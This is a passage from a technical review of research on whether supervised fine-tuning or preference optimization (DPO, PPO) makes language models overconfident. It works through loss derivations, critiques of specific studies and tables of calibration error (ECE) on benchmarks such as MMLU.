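and its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, where $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. That is why a 70 to 30 split has its minimum at a margin of about 0.85. With a single verdict, $q$ is 1 and the slope is negative at every margin. The loss falls from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.02 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, without ever reaching a minimum. Preference datasets, including the one for OLMo 2, normally record only a single verdict.

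A small margin can also mean a very large change in the model, because $\Delta$ includes the factor $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.85 means that the log-odds between the two responses have moved by 8.5. If the SFT model found them equally likely, the preferred response is now about 4,800 times as likely as the rejected one. This margin is the optimum when the data include every vote and three annotators in ten preferred the other response.

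Having only one verdict per pair affects PPO as well, since developers usually fit the reward model with the same kind of loss, and a single verdict pushes the difference in reward upward without limit. But they freeze the reward model before PPO begins, so the rewards are fixed and the formula for $\pi^*$ gives a definite stopping point. In DPO, the language model takes the place of the reward model and is still being trained, so further training on the same pairs continues to widen the margin.

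DPO and PPO also differ in which responses they constrain. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in a pair have shifted relative to each other. The loss can therefore decrease while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the probability they lose may go to responses outside the data. *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) attributes DPO's overconfidence to this lack of any constraint on absolute probabilities. PPO generates new responses from the current model, so a response that becomes more likely will eventually receive a score and count toward the penalty.

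In practice, DPO updates shrink as the margin $\Delta$ grows, because their size is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.02 at a margin of 4. Developers also make few passes over the data at a low learning rate. The loss's lack of a minimum is therefore a reason to expect pressure toward extreme probabilities, but it can't be used to estimate how overconfident a released model will be.

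PPO has a different weakness, because its optimum depends on the quality of the reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured responses that expressed high confidence, whatever their quality. PPO then trains the language model to express high confidence too. Parikh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that preference optimization quickly degrades calibration. However, the work measures the confidence that models state in words, which can rise without any change in the probabilities they assign to answer letters.

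### Preference collapse

The derivations so far concern the responses that receive rewards or preference labels, and MMLU's answer letters are not among them. Xiao and colleagues supply the missing link with what they call preference collapse. A model has collapsed on a pair of responses if its own preference is more one-sided than that of the annotators:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} \;>\; \mathbb{P}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

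where the right-hand side is the proportion of people who prefer $y_w$. In the DPO example above, the left-hand side is 0.9998 and the right-hand side is 0.70. Xiao and colleagues argue that this one-sidedness carries over to pairs the model has never seen, and from there to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test its central step. The reliability diagrams show that the models are overconfident on multiple-choice questions after alignment, but overconfidence from SFT would produce much the same diagrams. A direct test would measure collapse on preference pairs and overconfidence about answer letters in the same models, to see whether the models that have collapsed most are also the most overconfident.

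Their method for repairing calibration better supports the argument from objectives. They fine-tuned four aligned models for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter with no extra term to penalize miscalibration. The questions came from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). On other questions from the same three sources, the ECE of the Tülu 3 model fell from 0.195 to 0.024, while accuracy rose only from 62% to 64%. On ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069.

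In a second version of the experiment, Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 91%, but ECE ended up between 0.088 and 0.122, which they describe as poor calibration. Both versions used cross-entropy loss, so that loss alone doesn't guarantee calibration. Both also used questions in the same format as the test, whereas an SFT mix for a chat model consists mostly of other tasks.

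### Measurements of SFT and DPO models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions on base and instruct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The open-ended questions came from GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The definition of calibration is the same as when confidence is the probability of an answer letter, but here it applies to whole answers. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

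Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

Some base models, too, were miscalibrated when prompted to reason step by step about mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted miscalibration here, because a model that still has to work out a problem can't predict how its answers will be distributed. They also trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict that distribution from the GSM8K question alone. The models for which this was easier were also better calibrated, as the theory implies.

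In a comparison of models from the Zephyr series, Nakkiran and colleagues describe the DPO model as "significantly miscalibrated" and the base and SFT models as better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence in their study that preference optimization harms calibration, since the SFT and DPO models differ by a single training stage. However, it comes from one training run on one preference dataset, and the SFT model could have lost some calibration during SFT and still be better calibrated than the DPO model.

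The much larger comparison between base and instruct models can't settle the matter, because most of the instruct models have been through several training stages. They also include the Zephyr SFT model and the first Mistral-Instruct, neither of which had a reinforcement learning stage. Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" for breaking calibration in their November 2025 abstract, but in their ICLR 2026 abstract they blame "instruction-tuning procedures", which is closer to what the comparison can show.

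Results for RLVR fit the general argument about rewards, though RLVR uses no preference data. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that RLVR produced extremely overconfident models and that SFT gave much better calibration, even when the test data differed from the training data. The proposed cause is partly specific to reasoning models. Such a model settles on its decision during the reasoning, so the final token merely repeats the conclusion, and that token's probability is a poor indicator of whether the conclusion is right.

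Parikh and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on unfamiliar tests. They trained Qwen3 4B on MMLU with SFT, trained the resulting model further with DPO, and tested both models on five other datasets. They report averages over five random splits. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO | ECE after SFT | ECE after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
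| RewardBench 2 | 10.69 | 16.31 | 39.83 | 40.60 |
| SNLI | 36.25 | 39.10 | 18.48 | 17.67 |
| ANLI | 30.80 | 37.10 | 17.38 | 23.25 |
| TLDR | 24.70 | 27.70 | 33.51 | 35.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 37.39 | 40.43 | 19.87 | 23.11 |

DPO raised ECE on four of the five tests. The largest increase was on ANLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy also rose on ANLI, so worse answers can't explain the increase in ECE. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level both before and after DPO, its average confidence rose from about 48% to about 60%.

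The increases are small, however, compared with the calibration error already present after SFT. Averaged over the five tests, ECE was 25.8% after SFT and 27.9% after DPO. Parikh and colleagues did not report the same figures for the model before SFT, so their results don't show how much of the 25.8% came from SFT. The models also performed poorly on the new tasks. On ANLI, accuracy after SFT was below the 33% expected from random guessing with three equally common labels.

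When training and testing used the same dataset, DPO changed ECE even less. The largest change was on RewardBench 2, where ECE fell from 21.68% to 19.41%. On the other four tests, it rose by 0.02 to 1.55 points. These figures only weakly support the abstract's claim that preference-based alignment worsens miscalibration.

Another experiment by Parikh and colleagues suggests that DPO made the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right, even where ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, hardly changed. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the one in which the model was most confident. On SNLI, a simpler relative of ANLI, this gave 72.45% accuracy with the SFT model and 68.49% with the DPO model. With ordinary decoding, the DPO model had been more accurate, at 75.36% to 72.44%. The DPO model also did worse than the SFT model on three of the other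 four datasets when answers were chosen by confidence.

### The aligned models of Xiao and colleagues

Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration after alignment a universal issue, and the ECEs they report are often cited as evidence that alignment damages calibration. On their mix of MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA questions, ECE was 0.201 for a Mistral 7B model trained with DPO, 0.195 for the Tülu 3 model based on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.156 for the 7B version of OLMo 2 after DPO, and 0.142 for Vicuna 7B v1.5.

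The study can't show how often preference optimization leaves a model badly calibrated. The researchers say they deliberately selected four models with notably poor calibration. They passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its place in the sequence of training stages was unclear and partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. The selection suits the study's main purpose, which was to test a repair method.

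For Tülu 3, Xiao and colleagues also plot ECE after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. This is the right kind of evidence for the dispute, but in the text they argue from the aligned model's ECE of 0.195. There is also some doubt about which model they tested, because they call it the DPO model but cite the download page for the final Tülu 3 release, which was also trained with RLVR. If they tested that release, the last step in their plot combines the effects of DPO and RLVR.

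A more serious problem is that Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as trained with RLHF and report its ECE of 0.142 as the error of an RLHF model. According to their appendix, the research group LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, which is SFT. The appendix describes no reward model, preference judgments or reinforcement learning in Vicuna's training. Preference collapse can't explain Vicuna's overconfidence, because the model had no preference stage.

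If that description is right, Vicuna's result is evidence that SFT does the damage, because its ECE of 0.142 was only slightly below that of the OLMo 2 model, which had been through both SFT and DPO. But the two models have different base models and very different accuracies (43% for Vicuna and 62% for OLMo 2), so their similar ECEs don't show that DPO had no effect on OLMo 2. We also can't tell how much of Vicuna's ECE came from SFT, because Xiao and colleagues don't report the ECE of its base model, Llama 2.

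## The case that supervised instruction tuning does the damage

Vicuna's overconfidence would be puzzling if the loss used in SFT guaranteed calibration. It doesn't, because minimizing cross-entropy leads to calibration only on the distribution that supplied the training data. The quantity that SFT tries to lower is an average over that distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

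Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of instructions, and $p(y \mid x)$ is how often writers would answer instruction $x$ with response $y$. The inner average is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $p$, but each instruction is weighted by how often it occurs in $\mathcal{D}$. If exam questions never occur in $\mathcal{D}$, the model's probabilities for the answer letters A to D on those questions could take any values without changing the loss. The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues is limited in the same way.

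In a real network, training on one kind of question also changes the answers to other kinds, because they all depend on the same parameters. Suppose that tuning can change only one number, a factor that multiplies the log-odds of the model's top answer on every question. Before tuning, the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on two kinds of question. The SFT data contain only the first kind, and there the top answer matches the example response 95% of the time. The loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95, so training multiplies the log-odds by about 7.3, from 0.41 to 2.94. The model's confidence also rises to 0.95 on the second kind, which appears only in the test, but its top answer there is right 60% of the time.

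| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence before SFT | Confidence after SFT | Overconfidence gap after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the SFT data | 95% | 60% | 95% | 0 points |
| Unseen | 60% | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

The tuned model is perfectly calibrated on data like its SFT data and badly overconfident elsewhere. The example shows only how the damage could arise, because a network with billions of parameters can treat the two kinds of question differently. If the SFT data had less predictable answers than the test, tuning would instead make the model underconfident.

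Pretraining is less exposed to this problem because a web-scale corpus covers far more kinds of text than an SFT mix does, and probably includes many practice exams like those MMLU draws on. Calibration can shift even on the tuned task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that confidence became a poorer guide to answer quality in 112 of 216 configurations and a better one in the other 104.

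### Few examples, one response each

Many instructions have several good responses. If five names for a cat are equally good, the average loss across all writers' responses is lowest when the model gives each name a probability of 0.2. An SFT dataset usually contains only one of the five. The loss on that single example is 1.61 at a probability of 0.2, 0.11 at 0.9 and zero at 1, so the loss keeps falling until the model is certain of an arbitrary choice. DPO has a similar problem when each pair has only one preference label.

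This does little harm during the first pass over the data. Every example is new to the model, so the average loss on the next batch is a fair estimate of the loss over the whole distribution, and a model that had become too confident in one name would soon be trained on an example with another. From the second pass on, the model can lower the training loss by memorizing responses it has already seen. A small dataset and many passes, such as the 16 in InstructGPT's SFT stage, both make this easier.

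Machine-written responses can raise a model's confidence even if it sees each one only once. If nine in ten of them begin with the same phrase, a well-calibrated model trained on them should give that phrase a probability of 0.9. This confidence is correct for that text and becomes a fault only if the tuned model carries it over to questions whose answers it doesn't know.

All of this concerns the wording of long responses, whereas MMLU answers are single letters. Like the argument from preference collapse, the argument against SFT therefore depends on certainty about one kind of output spreading to another, and only measurements can show whether this happens.

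### Less varied features

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) gives a more formal reason to expect poor calibration on unseen tasks. A network computes numbers called features from a prompt, and its last layer turns them into probabilities. If fine-tuning makes the features rise and fall together, the last layer has fewer independent signals to work with.

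The argument uses a theorem that Oh and colleagues published in 2024. In outline, it states that

$$\text{error on unseen data} \;\le\; \text{error on training data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{a sampling term}.$$

"Error" is the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and those of an ideal, calibrated model. There are $d$ features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their correlation matrix. It approaches zero as some features become predictable from others. $\Delta$ is the combined error of the ideal model on both kinds of data. The sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. With two features, $\sigma_{\min}$ is one minus the absolute value of their correlation, so the fraction is 2 if they are uncorrelated and 20 if their correlation is 0.9.

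The theorem doesn't prove that SFT harms calibration, because it gives only an upper limit on the error, and a higher limit doesn't mean a higher error. The limit is also too loose to constrain a language model. The singular values of a correlation matrix average 1, so $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 1 and the fraction is at least $d$, which is in the thousands. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2, so the inequality holds for every model, however well or badly calibrated.

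The theorem's conditions are also strict. Each feature must have the same distribution in the training data and the unseen data, every pair of features must be jointly Gaussian, and the prediction must be a sum of functions of single features. A new task will often violate the first condition.

Huang, Lu and Zeng cite earlier papers for the claim that fine-tuning makes features less varied, but they don't measure this in their own models. Their argument also isn't specific to SFT, since DPO or PPO might reduce variety just as much. Measuring feature correlations and ECE at each checkpoint of one model series would be a direct test.

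### The first comparison of stages

The experimental case begins with Zhu and colleagues, who trained a model through both stages and measured its calibration along the way. They tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model Meta released in 2023, on one of two datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions and responses, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. The other dataset was 11,000 English instruction–response pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. When comparing the datasets, they sampled them to the same size, so the number of examples doesn't explain any difference in harm.

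Each run lasted three epochs, or passes over the data, and the researchers measured ECE after each one on three tests:

- **Text prediction:** The model predicts the token at a random position in a passage from the Pile, a large collection of English text.
- **Fact generation:** The model predicts the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage.
- **MMLU:** The model answers with a letter after seeing five solved examples.

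SFT generally raised ECE on all three. Full tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most, and calibration worsened as training went on in nearly every run. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so most of the increase in ECE must have come from changes in confidence. The researchers report ECE only in a bar chart, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

There were two exceptions, both on MMLU after a single epoch. The model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA itself, and so was a model tuned on Alpaca with LoRA, a lighter training method. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the OpenAssistant model improved because it had become better at following the instructions in the prompt. Its ECE rose quickly in later epochs, which fits the argument about repeated passes. SFT can therefore improve calibration on an unseen task if it stops early enough.

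Longer pretraining, by contrast, mostly improved calibration on facts and MMLU in Pythia, a family of base models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. The only sign of a reversal was a rise in MMLU ECE at the last checkpoint, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overfitting. They infer that larger and more varied instruction datasets would harm calibration less.

Their evidence on variety is weaker. They converted the responses in both datasets into vectors that represent meaning and plotted them. Alpaca's responses formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. But the datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the comparison can't show that variety is the cause. A better test would have one writer produce several datasets from different numbers of starting tasks.

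### LoRA and the mild effect of PPO

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained weights as they are and trains a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$, the tuned model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Zhu and colleagues used $r = 8$ in their SFT runs. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the usual size in LLaMA-7B, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. They applied the correction to only two matrices in each layer.

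On all three tests, models tuned with LoRA were better calibrated than fully tuned ones. Further epochs often changed the LoRA models' ECE by only about 0.001, but made the fully tuned models' calibration visibly worse. LoRA may help because its small correction leaves less room for memorizing responses and keeps the model closer to its calibrated starting point.

The study's best-known finding is that RLHF did little further harm. The researchers took the model trained on Alpaca for three epochs and trained it with PPO for up to three more. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses to Alpaca instructions. ECE did not rise noticeably, and more epochs of PPO did not make it worse.

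But the PPO stage used LoRA too, so the full SFT run and the PPO run differ in how much of the network they could change as well as in their objective. PPO's learning rate was also only about a twentieth of the rate in the LoRA version of SFT ($1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ against $3 \times 10^{-4}$). SFT with LoRA barely changed ECE from one epoch to the next, so we would expect a small change under PPO with LoRA even if the two objectives were equally harmful. A fair comparison would have to use LoRA for both stages or for neither.

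The starting point may also have mattered, because full tuning on Alpaca had already produced the worst calibration in the study, which left less room for further damage. The researchers also don't report how much PPO raised the reward, so the run may have changed the model very little. The results support their statement, when discussing this result, that RLHF "might not do further harm" better than the claim in their summary of findings that it helps maintain calibration.

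### ECE before and after SFT

More recent studies of label smoothing provide the numbers that are missing from this early work. Label smoothing changes the target in SFT. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 on each token of the example response, the loss at position $t$ becomes

$$-\sum_{v \in V}\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[v = y_t] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|V|}\right]\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

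where $V$ is the vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the smoothing rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the example token has a probability just above 0.9 and all other tokens share the rest equally. Repeated passes over a single response then have a stopping point short of certainty.

Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned three base models on each of three datasets, with and without smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The datasets were Alpaca, the Tülu 3 SFT mix and OpenHermes, a large set of mostly machine-written examples. They gave the models five solved examples before each MMLU question. The table shows ECE after SFT, first without smoothing and then with it.

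| SFT data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by at most about a point. It also lowered ECE on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage.

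For Mistral and Llama, Alpaca again did the most harm. OpenHermes did the least, although it too is largely machine-written, so machine authorship alone can't explain why Alpaca is so damaging. Alpaca's small number of starting tasks may explain it better, but the experiment doesn't isolate that factor either.

The table has no base models, whose calibration Huang, Lu and Zeng show only in diagrams. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give figures for base models in a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They tuned similar models and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The results below are for the Tülu 3 data, again with a smoothing rate of 0.1.

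| Model | Language | Base ECE | ECE after SFT | ECE after smoothed SFT | Accuracy, base → SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 0.020 | 0.092 | 0.049 | 60.3% → 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average of all | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 43.1% → 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B | English | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 57.6% → 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Average of all | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 35.4% → 39.1% |
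| Gemma 2 2B | English | 0.032 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 46.1% → 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Average of all | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 | 32.6% → 35.9% |

This is the strongest evidence that SFT alone can damage calibration. The researchers ran SFT themselves on the broad data mix from a recipe in current use, and the models before and after differ only by that stage. In English, ECE rose to about five times its original value in all three models, while Llama's accuracy hardly changed. If the tuned Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 70%, compared with at most 62% for the base model.

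The effect also appeared in languages that the tuning was not meant to teach. In Yoruba, which Huang and colleagues say does not occur in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. The theoretical argument leaves open whether certainty learned from one kind of text carries over to other kinds, and this result suggests that it does.

Mistral became better calibrated in some languages after SFT on the Tülu 3 data, though the paper describes the loss of calibration as common to all languages. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.072 to 0.063 in Amharic, from 0.070 to 0.050 in Bengali and from 0.066 to 0.050 in Hebrew. The base model had answered only 26% to 28% of the questions in these languages correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

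Mistral was also an exception on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Its average ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.129, while Llama's rose from 0.143 to 0.163 and Gemma's from 0.040 to 0.100. Mistral's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 31.2%, so its ECE could have fallen without the model becoming less confident.

### What smoothing can show

Because the smoothed and ordinary runs differ only in the SFT loss, much of the miscalibration after SFT must depend on how developers carry it out. The comparison doesn't establish that certainty about single responses was the cause, because smoothing pulls every probability toward an even spread over the vocabulary, which would reduce overconfidence from almost any source. Smoothing also doesn't always work well. In the multilingual study, Mistral's English ECE was still 0.095 with a smoothing rate of 0.1, more than four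 times the base model's.

The size of the damage is also uncertain. After SFT on the Tülu 3 data, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 0.341 on MMLU in the 2025 study and 0.174 on the English questions in the 2026 study. The data and base model were nominally the same, but the two studies tried different sets of learning rates. A single figure for the effect of SFT on a model therefore means little without the training settings.

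Gemma's result is odd for another reason. Huang, Lu and Zeng found that smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much more than the versions with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. They explain this by the width of the network, $D$, which is the number of features that reach the last layer. If each feature has a size of at most $\sigma_h$ and the last layer's weight matrix $C$ has norm $\sigma_C$, then the vector of logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) satisfies

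$$\lVert C^{\top} h \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sigma_C\, \sigma_h \sqrt{D}.$$

A narrow model can therefore produce only limited differences between logits. With a large vocabulary, these differences are too small to put nearly all the probability on one token, so smoothing has little to correct.

Gemma 2 2B was the most overconfident model in the study, although by this reasoning its width of only 2,304 and vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens should make it less prone to overconfidence. The researchers point to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits. But a cap makes logits smaller, which by their own formula should make high confidence harder to reach. The limit also concerns the whole vocabulary, while the confidence in an MMLU answer depends only on the differences between the logits of four letters. The reasoning may hold for the small Llama models, but it doesn't explain Gemma's behaviour.

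Neither study includes a preference stage, so they show that SFT alone can make a model overconfident, but not how much DPO or PPO would add. Xiao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.195 for a Tülu 3 model after DPO, but they used a different mix of questions, so subtracting the SFT figures from theirs wouldn't show how much of the error came from DPO.

### Mixed results from 2023

Some older comparisons give less support to the case against SFT. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's base model PaLM with Flan-PaLM, which Google had tuned on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The test questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and from AmbigQA, which includes searches with more than one reasonable meaning. Neither dataset was in the tuning data.

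Confidence here was the probability the model assigned to the whole written answer. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PaLM | 51.7% | 0.141 | 0.843 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-PaLM | 65.8% | 0.098 | 0.833 |
| AmbigQA | PaLM | 44.8% | 0.316 | 0.731 |
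| AmbigQA | Flan-PaLM | 57.6% | 0.356 | 0.698 |

Cole and colleagues write that instruction tuning worsened calibration, but their figures show expected calibration error (ECE) falling by almost a third on Natural Questions and rising on AmbigQA. Only the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones declined on both tests. The rise in ECE on AmbigQA is hard to assess because the model could write out an interpretation of the question before answering, and longer outputs have lower probabilities. The researchers acknowledge this complication.

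They also measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's most likely one, which avoids this problem. By that measure, ECE rose on both tests, from 0.103 to 0.137 on Natural Questions and from 0.120 to 0.137 on AmbigQA. Whether tuning harmed calibration on Natural Questions depends on how one defines confidence.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) pose a more direct challenge in *SuperHF*. They tuned LLaMA-7B, the same base model that Zhu and colleagues used, on 12,379 examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and responses written by Databricks employees. They then ran PPO both from this tuned model and directly from LLaMA, which makes the study a rare test of the order of the stages.

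They also tried their own method, SuperHF, which replaces PPO with supervised training. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that response with cross-entropy and a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The table gives the mean squared distance between each model's calibration curve on MMLU and the diagonal.

| Starting model | No further training | After PPO | After SuperHF |
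|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT on Dolly | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

SFT cut calibration error by more than half, and PPO after SFT raised it by about a quarter. Both results favour the view that preference optimization is the harmful stage. SuperHF, when applied after SFT, also used a reward model but lowered the error, which suggests that PPO's objective caused the increase rather than the preferences. Mukobi and colleagues also suspect PPO's objective.

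Applying PPO directly to LLaMA lowered the calibration error from 0.0212 to 0.0162. But that run did not noticeably raise the reward, so it is weak evidence of how PPO affects calibration when it succeeds in teaching preferences.

The error measure has weaknesses too. It gives every bin equal weight, however few answers the bin contains, so a few unusual answers could account for part of the differences. It also covers all four options rather than only the top one. LLaMA never gave any option a probability above 0.9, so its curve has one bin fewer than most of the other models' curves.

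The improvement after SFT is nevertheless compatible with Zhu and colleagues' results. Mukobi and colleagues tuned on text written by people and used LoRA with $r = 4$, an even smaller correction than in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues also saw MMLU calibration improve at first under similar conditions. In their study, calibration worsened with full tuning and repeated epochs, so the evidence that SFT harms calibration is much stronger for heavy tuning than for a light first pass.

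## The case that both stages contribute

The case against SFT and the case against preference optimization are compatible, because each stage could make a model more overconfident in a different way. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that studied label smoothing) propose that SFT narrows the range of answers to which a model gives non-negligible probability, and that preference optimization then widens the gap in probability between the top answer and the others. They counted confident mistakes after every stage of two checkpoint series, Zephyr and Tülu 3.

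### Entropy and logit margin

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v).$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log k$ when $k$ tokens are equally likely, so $e^{H}$ can be read as the effective number of options. The logit margin is the difference between the two highest logits, which equals the log of the ratio between the two highest probabilities:

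$$M = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \log\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}}.$$

Suppose a model has ten possible first tokens for an answer. The table shows two ways its confidence can rise by 20 points.

| | Top token | Second token | Other eight together | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.89 | 0.69 |
| After narrowing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| After widening the margin | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 2.08 |

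Narrowing takes probability from the eight unlikely tokens and leaves the ratio between the top two unchanged, while widening the margin takes probability from the runner-up. Neither change makes the top token more likely to be right, so a model that was calibrated at 0.40 ends up overconfident by 40 points. Widening the margin also lowered entropy, from 1.11 to 0.85, so a fall in entropy alone doesn't show which change took place.

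The loss functions give some reason to expect this division of labour. In SFT, the upward push on the logit of an example token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so the push shrinks as $p$ rises. Huang and colleagues expect it to fade early, because people word the same thing differently and $p$ tends to settle between about 0.60 and 0.85. That may not hold when developers train on the same responses many times.

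DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which can favour the answer that was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a training step lowers the log-probability of the last one. The gradient raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.50, +0.30, +0.15 and −0.95, and the probabilities become 0.58, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.01. Only the top token's probability rises, and its logit margin over the second token grows from 0.51 to 0.71. According to the thesis, the effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it increasingly is during DPO.

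### Confident errors in base and instruct models

Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of base and instruct models on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which is built from Wikidata entries, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA. The models generated short answers, always using the most likely next token. The researchers measured confidence, $\bar{p}$, as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if $\bar{p}$ was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and agreed with the automatic scoring on 493.

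The table shows each measure for the base model, then the instruct model. The share of confident answers that were wrong is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
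| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors, meaning wrong answers given a confidence of 0.95 or more, were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruct models as in the base models. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives that much confidence. All five base models met that standard, but none of the instruct models did. The instruct models' confident answers were therefore less reliable, not just more numerous. A test with plain prompts showed that part of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format.

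Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, which would raise ECE even if confidence had stayed the same. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level before and after tuning, the lost accuracy accounts for 22% to 41% of the rise in ECE, and higher confidence accounts for the rest.

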